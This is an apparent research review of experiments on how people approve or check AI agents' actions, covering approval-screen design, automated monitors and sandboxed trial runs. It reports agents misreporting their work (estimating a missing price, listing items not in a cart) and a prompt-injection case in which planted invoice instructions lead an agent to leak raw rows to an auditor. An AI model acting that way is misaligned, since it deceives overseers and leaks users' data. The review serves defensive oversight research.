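Habituation is a weakening response to something encountered repeatedly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured it by scanning people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with later showings. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance between showings, and the brain's response to it fell much less.

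In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined during the week but partly recovered overnight. They then ran a three-week experiment in which people saw warnings while installing apps on their own phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but those who saw changing designs kept heeding them more than those who saw the standard one.

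The phone experiment is the more useful of the two for approval screens because it measured what people did. A scan can show that a familiar warning gets less visual attention, but not that the person would have answered differently after a closer look. Habituation also has limits, since the short identity check that Green and colleagues studied in emergency departments kept most of its effect for two years.

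Varying a prompt's design might draw a reviewer's attention to it, but she will learn nothing from it if it shows only an unreadable command. Moving the buttons around would also make misclicks more likely. A safer way to vary the screen is to highlight whatever differs from the requests she usually sees, such as a new recipient or a folder the agent has never accessed.

### Rare targets

Even a reviewer who looks carefully at each request may miss harmful ones because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, gave people an artificial airport baggage screening task. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this effect. *Individual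 differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though image difficulty and working conditions also contribute to these rates.

Signal detection theory offers one explanation. Suppose a searcher wants to make as few errors as possible and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. She should then report a target only if what she sees is at least

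(1 − p)/p

times as likely with a target present as without one, where p is the share of images that contain a target. If half of them do, the ratio is 1. If one in 100 does, it is 99. She may see just as well as before, but she now demands far stronger evidence.

Missing a harmful action and vetoing a safe one are seldom equally bad. In the running example, one action in 500 is harmful, a miss costs $1,000 and a false veto costs $5. The required ratio would be 499 if the two errors cost the same, but a miss costs 200 times as much, so the ratio is about 2.5. A reviewer who responds to rarity but not to the stakes will therefore approve too many actions. Raising the reward for finding a target seems to help, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the effect of rarity. Beck and colleagues instead offered a bonus for overall accuracy, which only the top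 tenth could win.

Some misses happen simply because people fall into a rhythm of pressing the "no target" key when nearly every image is harmless. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suspected that people sometimes saw the target just as they pressed the wrong key. When participants were allowed to correct their last answer, they caught many of their misses. These errors were slips in Norman's sense, and a short hold after approval gives a reviewer the same chance to correct such slips.

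*Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) reports a limit to this remedy. In a more realistic baggage search task, people still missed many rare targets although they could change their answers. An option to correct only helps people who notice the target after answering, so it cannot help a reviewer who has misread a long command and doesn't realize it.

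Other remedies have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Neither making people answer more slowly nor having two people search together improved detection of rare targets. Detection improved only when the researchers mixed in bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people whether they had answered correctly, but this also produced more false alarms. By contrast, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which people working in pairs missed significantly less. The benefit of a second person may depend on how the two divide the work.

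A company could copy the bursts by planting harmless test requests that look dangerous and telling reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image. Test requests would also take up reviewers' time and might raise the number of false vetoes, as the bursts did. They are most clearly useful for measuring how often reviewers miss dangerous requests, which can't be determined from an approval log.

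### Pilots who had to give consent

Approval by consent assumes that people will notice reasons to reject an action before they approve it. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this assumption with 30 Boeing 757 pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). The aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry out the clearances, and each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have stopped.

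The conflicts were of two kinds that Olson and Sarter had defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another rule, or it may be impossible, like a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound, but the automation does either less or more than the pilot expects when carrying it out.

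The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected, which is very similar to an AI agent overreaching. The pilots were professionals who could see the instruments directly and had full power to refuse.

Olson (2001) writes in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots of automated aircraft tend to check the instruments that will confirm what they expect, so they are less likely to notice other changes. For instance, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the approach, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. A pilot who has only moved to a parallel runway still needs those limits,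 but she checks the runway, finds it correct and has no reason to look for the deletion.

A reviewer who asked an agent to delete old branches would likewise check the branch names. If the same command also changed who may edit the project, she could miss that change and approve the command, even after carefully checking everything she thought to check. The screen therefore has to draw attention to effects that nobody requested, because simply including them somewhere may not be enough. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

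*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected conflicts less well, and so did pilots with low trust in the automation. The first result is easy to understand, but the second seems to contradict Beck and colleagues, whose sceptics did better. The people checking emissions tables had the answer in front of them, while the pilots had to predict what a complicated system would do. Scepticism may help only if a person knows where to look.

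### Telling people to check

The easiest way to encourage careful review is to ask for it. Skitka tried this in a second experiment with the same flight task and 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, told another that they had to, and taught a third about commission and omission errors and how to prevent them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

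Students who had learned about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must check. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person made a difference. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

Training about automation bias therefore has some value, which supports the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of it, but even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The result for pairs is weaker evidence about the Act's two-person check. Both students watched one display together, and the second also had arithmetic problems to solve. The Act requires two separate confirmations, so each person has less reason to rely on the other.

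### Deciding first and waiting

A more demanding approach, called "cognitive forcing", changes what people have to do before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs in an experiment with 199 participants, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictured meals. In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. The comparison groups either had no AI or immediately saw its suggestion in one of two versions, both with explanations.

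People followed a smaller share of wrong suggestions with the forcing designs than with the versions that showed a suggestion and an explanation at once, but they still followed some. The forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that were most effective at keeping them from following wrong suggestions.

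That last finding is a problem for companies that choose designs by user satisfaction. It matters even more for agents, because many products let users turn approval off. A forcing screen that appears all day could lead more people to do so and lose the protection of prompts.

The evidence on delay by itself is mixed. A short wait helped emergency doctors avoid wrong-patient orders, but slower answers did not help people find rare targets. This may be because a doctor can use the wait to compare the name on the screen with the patient she has in mind, while a searcher who has finished looking may just wait for the key to work again.

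In Beck and colleagues' statistical model, people who spent more time on the task were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct values. Participants chose their own pace, so the link between time and accuracy may exist because careful people work more slowly. On average, participants spent 54 seconds on tables with a wrong value and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one, so they did not slow down where it would have helped most.

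### Acting on the key detail

In the hospital trial by Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, re-entering a patient's details worked better than clicking. Entering details by hand seems to help pilots too. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of software that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them.

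Beck and colleagues show how the same idea can go wrong. Half of their participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked the AI's value as incorrect. These participants corrected less often and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Accuracy was therefore similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

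The requirement made rejecting a value more work than accepting it, because accepting took one click and rejecting meant finding a number in the table and typing it. Many approval screens create the same imbalance by asking for a reason after a refusal but not after an approval. In the payment example, the reviewer types the invoice total before she sees the agent's figure, so both answers take her the same effort. A company that needs reasons for refusals can ask for them after the action has been stopped and make the question optional.

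When a miss does far more harm than a false veto, a requirement that leads to fewer false vetoes but more misses makes review less safe, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

### Making a check cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested making AI answers easier to check, rather than adding effort by forcing people to think. In five experiments with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Tracing a route through a large maze takes work, but checking a marked route takes a few seconds. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. They helped less when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance, unlike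 the bonus for the top tenth in the emissions task.

Their argument is that people weigh the effort of a check against its likely benefit. In a simplified form, a reviewer checks when

q·g > e

where q is the chance she gives to the proposal being wrong, g is what she gains by catching an error and e is the cost of the check. Suppose she thinks 1% of proposals are wrong and catching one is worth $20 to her. A check is then worth 20 cents, or about 16 seconds at $46 an hour. She will compare two numbers that stand side by side, but she will not spend two minutes opening a file to find one of them.

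An explanation can fail for the same reason. A fluent paragraph about why the agent chose these branches may be easy to read but give the reviewer no quick way to check whether it is true. A list of each branch's last change, taken from the server, would let her check the claim. The agent that invented figures from unreadable bills could presumably have written a convincing explanation too, but it could not have matched those figures to the images.

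### Two modes of review

It makes sense to have both a fast and a slow review mode, because slowing down every request will wear out reviewers or lead them to switch the system off, while speeding up every request will let through errors that take thought to catch. The table combines features that separate experiments support, but no experiment has tested the two modes as complete designs.

| | Fast mode | Careful mode |
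|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Slips and errors visible at a glance | Questions of authority, purpose or unexpected effects |
| First step | The reviewer sees the proposal | She enters the key detail or states what she expects |
| Evidence | A short comparison on the same screen | The original source and all effects, with unrequested ones first |
| Effort | One click for either answer | The same work for either answer |
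| Time | A short limit is acceptable if the action can be undone | No countdown |
| Afterwards | Undo or a brief hold | A hold and, for very high stakes, a separate second check |

The comparison of hard and soft stops also works for the two modes, once it includes the cost of the extra review. Careful review is better when

p·L·(d_careful − d_fast) > extra review cost + (1 − p)·(f_careful − f_fast)·B

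Suppose careful review takes an extra minute, which costs 77 cents, and raises the catch rate from 70% to 90%. It also raises false vetoes of actions worth $5 from 3% to 5%, which adds about ten cents. Careful review then pays if the probability that an action is harmful (p) times the loss it would cause (L) exceeds about $4.33. A harmful action would have to cost more than about $2,200 if one action in 500 is harmful, or about $87 if one in 20 is. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

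The reviewer's suspicion is a poor trigger for switching from fast to careful review. People who checked emissions tables spent no more time on wrong values than on correct ones, and Rosbach and colleagues found that confidence in an assisted answer was associated with greater reliance on the AI. The agent's stated confidence is also a poor trigger, because an agent that has misunderstood the request may be just as sure of its plan. Software can trigger the switch using facts that depend on neither, such as whether the action can be undone, how many people it affects, whether the recipient is new and whether the command has effects the user did not mention.

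Such a request should not return to the fast mode just because the queue is busy, because under time pressure the pilots missed more conflicts and the pathology experts relied more heavily on the AI. If nobody has time for a careful review, a risky action should wait or go to another person, unless waiting is more dangerous. The careful screen should also appear rarely enough that people don't learn to rush through it, though none of these experiments shows how rarely that is.

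### From single judgements to long tasks

In nearly all these experiments, participants make one judgement at a time. The evidence is on the screen, the correct answer is known, and one answer does not change the next question. An agent's task may meet none of these conditions, especially when harm builds up over several steps that each look harmless.

Laboratory tasks also leave out what happens after a veto, when an agent often tries another route to the same goal. Suppose a reviewer misses a harmful action 30% of the time and the agent proposes it in up to three different forms, stopping only if one is approved. If her chance of a miss is the same each time and unaffected by earlier refusals, the action has about a 66% chance of getting through (1 − 0.7³). In practice a refusal probably makes her more alert, but a catch rate for single requests can still greatly overstate protection over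 a whole task.

Harmful proposals were also common in these experiments, and real reviewers may miss a larger share if they see fewer of them. They may also tire, as in a coding experiment where the catch rate fell over the session. But real reviewers also have advantages, since a programmer knows her own project and is affected by the result. The laboratory figures could therefore be too high or too low for any particular job, and they are more useful for judging which designs help than for predicting how many harmful actions a reviewer will stop.

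In a long task, a reviewer cannot write out her own 40-step plan before she looks at the agent's. She could instead state, before the work begins, which branches the agent must not delete, how much it may spend and whom it may contact. Software could then check every step against those limits and switch to careful review when a step might break one. This keeps the main advantage of deciding first, because she sets the limits before the agent's plan can influence her.

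## Experiments on what to show the person approving an agent's action

A limit that a user sets in advance only helps if someone can tell when an action breaks it. Hossain and colleagues use an example to show how hard that can be. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent obeys them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

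The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. If the agent had followed the user's instructions, it could have put the totals in report.csv and asked the same question in the same words. If the prompt shows only the next step, even a careful reviewer can't tell the safe case from the harmful one, and she has no particular reason to open the file. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because someone can see it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. In a local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, the request itself contains the evidence.

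A routine-looking command can also have hidden effects, as in some of the file-damage reports. In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". The command follows instructions in a separate file that the prompt doesn't show, so in one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another it deletes the source code and the project's history.

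Many reviewers look at the details that appear normal in both examples. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 31.8% said they check the named file and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

### Four displays of a request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better display would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave 20 people each of four displays. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them according to four principles:

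- Quote the user's restriction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from an independent record, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
- Describe the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one statement.
- Link every claim to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

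In the invoice example, the ledger quotes the user's instruction at the top. Above the buttons, it shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the effect with the instruction herself. Leaving out a verdict also kept the test of the ledger against the log fair, since a verdict would have been an extra fact.

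Each person judged 12 requests, six harmless and six harmful, which made 960 decisions. The requests were about email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Some came at the end of 12-step tasks.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
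| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. People shown the log approved 27 fewer harmful requests, out of 120, than people shown the short description. People shown the ledger approved ten fewer than those shown the log. Only this smaller difference shows the value of better arrangement, because the log and the ledger contained the same facts.

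It is also uncertain. Each person made 12 decisions, and a naturally suspicious person would refuse more requests with any display, so the researchers couldn't treat the 960 decisions as independent. They used a statistical model of the form

log-odds of approval = display + subject area + length of task + order of request + participant + scenario

After these adjustments, the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval for the change, −19.7 to 3.8). The data are therefore consistent with a reduction of nearly 20 points, no effect, or a small increase. The researchers did not register their analysis plan before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory.

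It is just as unclear whether the ledger led people to approve fewer harmless actions. The adjusted difference was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5. The evidence on speed is slightly firmer. People with the ledger decided about 5.4 seconds faster than people with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds faster, which just excludes zero.

The ledger looked most useful after long tasks. In 12-step workflows, people approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved seven of 30. For example, an agent might copy private rows into one file, merge that file into a second and export part of the second as a third. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. These subgroups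 are small and overlap, so the results are only tentative evidence of where the design fails.

The expected-value rule gives a rough idea of whether the fuller displays are worth their cost. With the values from the running example, the log is worth using instead of the short description if the chance of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds about $2.19. The threshold for the ledger is about $1.65. The product in that example is $2, so the ledger would be just worthwhile and the log would not. The calculation treats median times as averages and takes the raw percentages at face value, so the ranking of the log and the ledger could easily change.

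### Where the facts come from

Every statement on the ledger in the experiment was true, but a working product would have to produce these statements itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this purpose. It records the calls that the agent makes and what they do, and it ignores the agent's own account, which may be incomplete or false. For each file, it keeps a set of possible sources. If an agent writes a file z after reading the files z₁ to zₖ, then

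L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where L(z) is the set of sources for z. The new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it, whether or not the agent copied anything. This keeps private data from dropping out of the record when the agent renames or merges files. It also means that a correct file of totals has the raw invoice rows among its sources, because the agent had to add them up. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent derived the file as well as where the data came from.

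It then gives one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. In a test with 120 prepared violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. The 120 violations were five variants each of 24 scenarios, so they were less varied than 120 separate scenarios would be.

When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's instructions, the monitor flagged 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15. A general warning about sensitive data is thus a poor substitute for the restriction the user set for the task. The monitor also missed more violations when it could see only part of the agent's activity, flagging 51 of the 80.

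If people caught none of the violations that the monitor missed or couldn't judge, the ledger's catch rate would fall from about 76% to 68%, the same as the log's. That assumption is pessimistic, because the event history remains on the screen and someone might spot the problem there. Still, the ledger's small advantage over the log could disappear if the software behind it is only moderately reliable.

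Software can also block clear violations without asking anyone. When the monitor did this for two small language models, the number of harmful runs in which the agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks. Blocking every "unknown" case prevented more harmless tasks when records were incomplete, reducing the share completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a person with a note on the missing evidence.

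For the "make clean" command, the missing facts are in the project's files rather than in the agent's earlier steps. Wu and colleagues' software, Caper, obtains them by running each command in a sealed copy of the workspace before anyone approves it. It then reports which files the command changed, which passwords or other protected files it read, and whether it tried to connect to the internet. In one case, Caper reduced 165 kilobytes of raw activity to a 3.4-kilobyte report, which showed that a supposed dependency check had read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers.

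To test this, Wu and colleagues extended the set of hidden side effects created by Zhong and colleagues. In 102 tasks, an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Another 102 tasks used the same commands with harmless tools. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. Approval systems that judged only the text could not tell the two versions of a task apart because the text was the same. Caper is Wu and colleagues' own product, and they ran each task only once.

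Caper's reviewer is also a language model, so the results show which facts distinguish safe commands from harmful ones, but not how well a person would read the report. Caper cuts off the network during the trial run because it couldn't take back an email or payment. A trial run wouldn't show that report.csv breaks the user's rule unless someone had kept track of where the file came from.

### Reading an agent's activity record

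A reviewer may receive the record of a whole task instead of a single request. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of such records with 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, from Microsoft Research, where most of the researchers work. All the participants worked for a large technology company, and eight took part in both of the first two studies.

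In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the existing display, which lists every step, summarises groups of steps and includes screenshots. One task was to calculate a family's savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the children's price, so it estimated the price, and only three people noticed. In another task, the record listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the record.

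The second study compared three prototypes. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People rejected 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They spent about 525 seconds per task with the specification and about 390 with each of the others. Each prototype came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of these results.

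People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent with a sensible plan can still read the wrong line of a table, and a flowchart doesn't show such errors. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes something similar among people supervising agents on manipulative websites. They divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they judged its behaviour more than the page. Supervision still helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but mainly because people often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, which would also end some harmless tasks.

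In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the step and screenshot that supported it. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks using both this display and the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Average | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
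| Time to judge an answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed the error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The researchers report the size of each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the difference divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They found no meaningful improvement in accuracy (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94). The difference in time taken when people found an error was −0.65, but its interval also includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12). The increase in confidence among people who missed an error was 0.85 (interval 0.01 to 1.88). None of these results is secure, because the study had only 12 participants.

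The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one didn't help them find more errors. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. People who missed an error were more certain with the new display that the answer was right.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements misled reviewers. They had added the marks by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark, and a reviewer could mistake the agent's claim for the result of an independent check. Participants could also use the internet freely and often repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

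### Passing tests and hidden defects

A passed test can reassure people as a green check mark does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew basic Python six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail and produced a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden defect but passed the tests. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

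The hidden defects were small logic errors. One program added up gym members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Another merged overlapping classes into one time slot, but also merged classes that followed each other without overlapping. People could find these errors by reading the code or by trying a suitable example, such as a charge and a refund of the same amount, which should leave a balance of zero.

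Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from one in 12 for the merged classes to nine in 12 for the refunds, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants' average confidence that the code met all the requirements ranged only from 3.83 to 4.50 out of 5 across tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 after 34 of the 43 failures (79%).

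Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the person did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus two fixed by other routes |

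The largest loss came between the first two steps. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk. Both actions would look like oversight in an activity log, but neither was likely to reveal that the program ignored refunds. In five attempts, people got a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

Typing and mouse movement were also poor signs of careful work. People who fixed a defect spent more of the task not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements did not do so reliably. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful than ratings of confidence. Among the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the defect they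 fixed. Because people use the scale differently, this helps only when comparing ratings from the same person.

Feedback may have improved the checks, though practice could also explain the improvement. The researchers showed people their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. People did extra checking about equally often in both rounds, but more of their checks in the second round addressed the relevant risk. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that one success makes people relax.

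### Precision, speed and confidence compared

People had a different task in each of the three projects. In the first, they decided whether an action could go ahead. At Microsoft, they judged an answer after the agent had finished. In the programming experiment, they had to find and repair a defect. The figures below therefore can't be used to rank the displays.

| | Consequence-based approval | Microsoft's third study | *Looks Fine to Me* |
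|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or faulty work caught | 45% with the short description, 76% with the ledger | 54% with either display | 39% of hidden defects fixed |
| Good work rejected | 8% and 14% | 8% with the old display, none with the new | Not reported |
| Time | 16 and 33 seconds | Nearly 4 minutes with either display | 5.8 minutes when missed, 10.8 when fixed |
| Confidence | Closer to actual accuracy with the ledger | Higher after misses with the new display | High after most misses |

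Speed means something different in each column. The ledger seems to have saved time because people didn't have to connect events in a log themselves. Microsoft's display may have helped people find an error sooner, but only when they would have found it anyway. In the programming experiment, people who fixed a defect took nearly twice as long, though they must have spent some of that time on the repair. A designer who measures only the time to a decision can't tell whether reviewers found the evidence faster or stopped looking for it.

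The results for confidence seem to conflict, because it became more accurate with the ledger but more misleading with Microsoft's display. Hossain and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which is the average of

(c − o)²

where c is the person's stated probability of being right, and o is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower scores are better. The score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the ledger. But people with the ledger were also right more often, 80.8% of the time compared with 68.3%, and that alone lowers the score. Someone who always stated a confidence equal to her group's accuracy would score 0.217 with the short description and 0.155 with the ledger. The real scores were only slightly better, so they give little sign that people knew which of their answers were wrong. Hossain and colleagues do not report how confident people were when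 they approved a harmful request, so the ledger could have the same problem as Microsoft's display.

For this reason, asking "How sure are you?" before approval would be a weak safeguard. A question about the content, such as "Does this file contain anything besides totals?", would at least make the reviewer consider the relevant risk.

### What a request should contain

The experiments support including four things in a request, some more strongly than others. The exact action is the easiest to justify. People who saw the real file and recipient approved fewer harmful requests than those who saw a short description, but took about seven seconds longer. In the invoice example, the request should name report.csv and the auditor's address as the software will use them, and the approval should lapse if the agent changes the file afterwards.

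The user's restriction should appear beside the action in her own words. No experiment has measured how much this alone helps people, because Hossain and colleagues introduced it together with the log. The indirect evidence is good, however, since without the restriction their monitor missed most cumulative violations. Showing the restriction matters even more if the reviewer is a colleague who never saw the original instructions.

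Stating the combined effect makes the invoice request recognisable as harmful: "This file contains 4,212 invoice rows. Sending it will give them to the auditor." It is uncertain whether this statement works better than a complete log, but a log takes longer to read, and a prompt with neither gives the reviewer no way to find the violation. The statement should describe the effect without a green check mark or a general assurance that the action is safe. A wrong assurance could mislead the reviewer, just as the agent's own claims did in Microsoft's study, and Hossain and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether people would notice false statements on their ledger.

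Finally, the reviewer needs evidence she can check quickly. One click could open the first ten rows of report.csv, so she could see at once that they aren't totals. For code, a request could show what the tests covered and what they left out. The people who missed the refund defect would have known where to look if they had read "Tests passed; refunds not tested", but "All tests passed" would have reassured them. If the software can't establish where part of a file came from, the request should identify that part and let her inspect it before the file is sent.

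## Experiments on when agents should ask and who sets the rules

A clear request for approval can still come too late. If an agent puts the wrong item in a shopping cart at the second of 16 steps and the user sees only the finished cart, she has to find the error, correct it and wait while the agent repeats most of its work. If the agent stops after every step, it saves her little work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the schedule of checks between these extremes that takes the least time. Other experiments have tested whether users can settle some decisions in advance with standing rules, and whether an automated reviewer catches more than a person does.

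### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. After a first task in which they checked every step, participants checked only the finished result. They nearly always worked in the same order. First they confirmed the result by comparing the final screen with what they had wanted. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the problem by reading the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then told the agent how to correct that step and waited for it to redo everything from there. Of the 40 tasks, 35 reached the diagnosis stage and 33 reached correction.

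Errors could be difficult to diagnose. In the most common kind of error, the agent's list of actions did not match what it had done. For example, one list included a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. In three of the cooking games, people noticed an unexpected result but never found the first error, because they expected the agent to fix it later.

Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. One agent let them take control at any moment, but six said this still left them unsure when to look.

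### Where to place the checks

From these four stages, Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses when the agent should stop. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent will next stop after step j. The expected time until the task is finished correctly is

T(i, j) = C + P·V(j) + Σ Q(m)·[(m − i)·D + F + (j − m + 1)·R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time she needs to confirm the result at step j. P is the chance that all the steps since i are correct. If they are, she continues from j, and V(j) is the shortest expected time from there. The sum covers every step m where the first error could have occurred, and Q(m) is the chance that it occurred there. If it did, she inspects the steps up to m, at D seconds each, and spends F seconds explaining the correction. The agent then repeats steps m to j, at R seconds each, and she continues from the last correct step, m − 1. The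 formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. F doesn't affect the best schedule either, because she has to explain every error at some point.

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the task. Zhou and colleagues simulated image editing with an agent that gets 91% of steps right, a confirmation time of ten seconds, and three seconds to inspect and ten to redo each step. With one step left, the expected time in seconds is

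V = 10 + 0.09·(3 + 10 + V)

which gives 12.3 seconds. V appears on both sides because the repeated step can fail again. With two steps left, stopping after each one takes an average of 24.5 seconds and stopping once at the end takes 15.8, so the agent should carry on.

Longer tasks change the answer, because an early error then spoils more of the later work. If a task has 2h steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, the model implies that one extra check at the halfway point saves time when

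h²·R·(1 − p)/p + D·(1 − pʰ)²/(1 − p) > C

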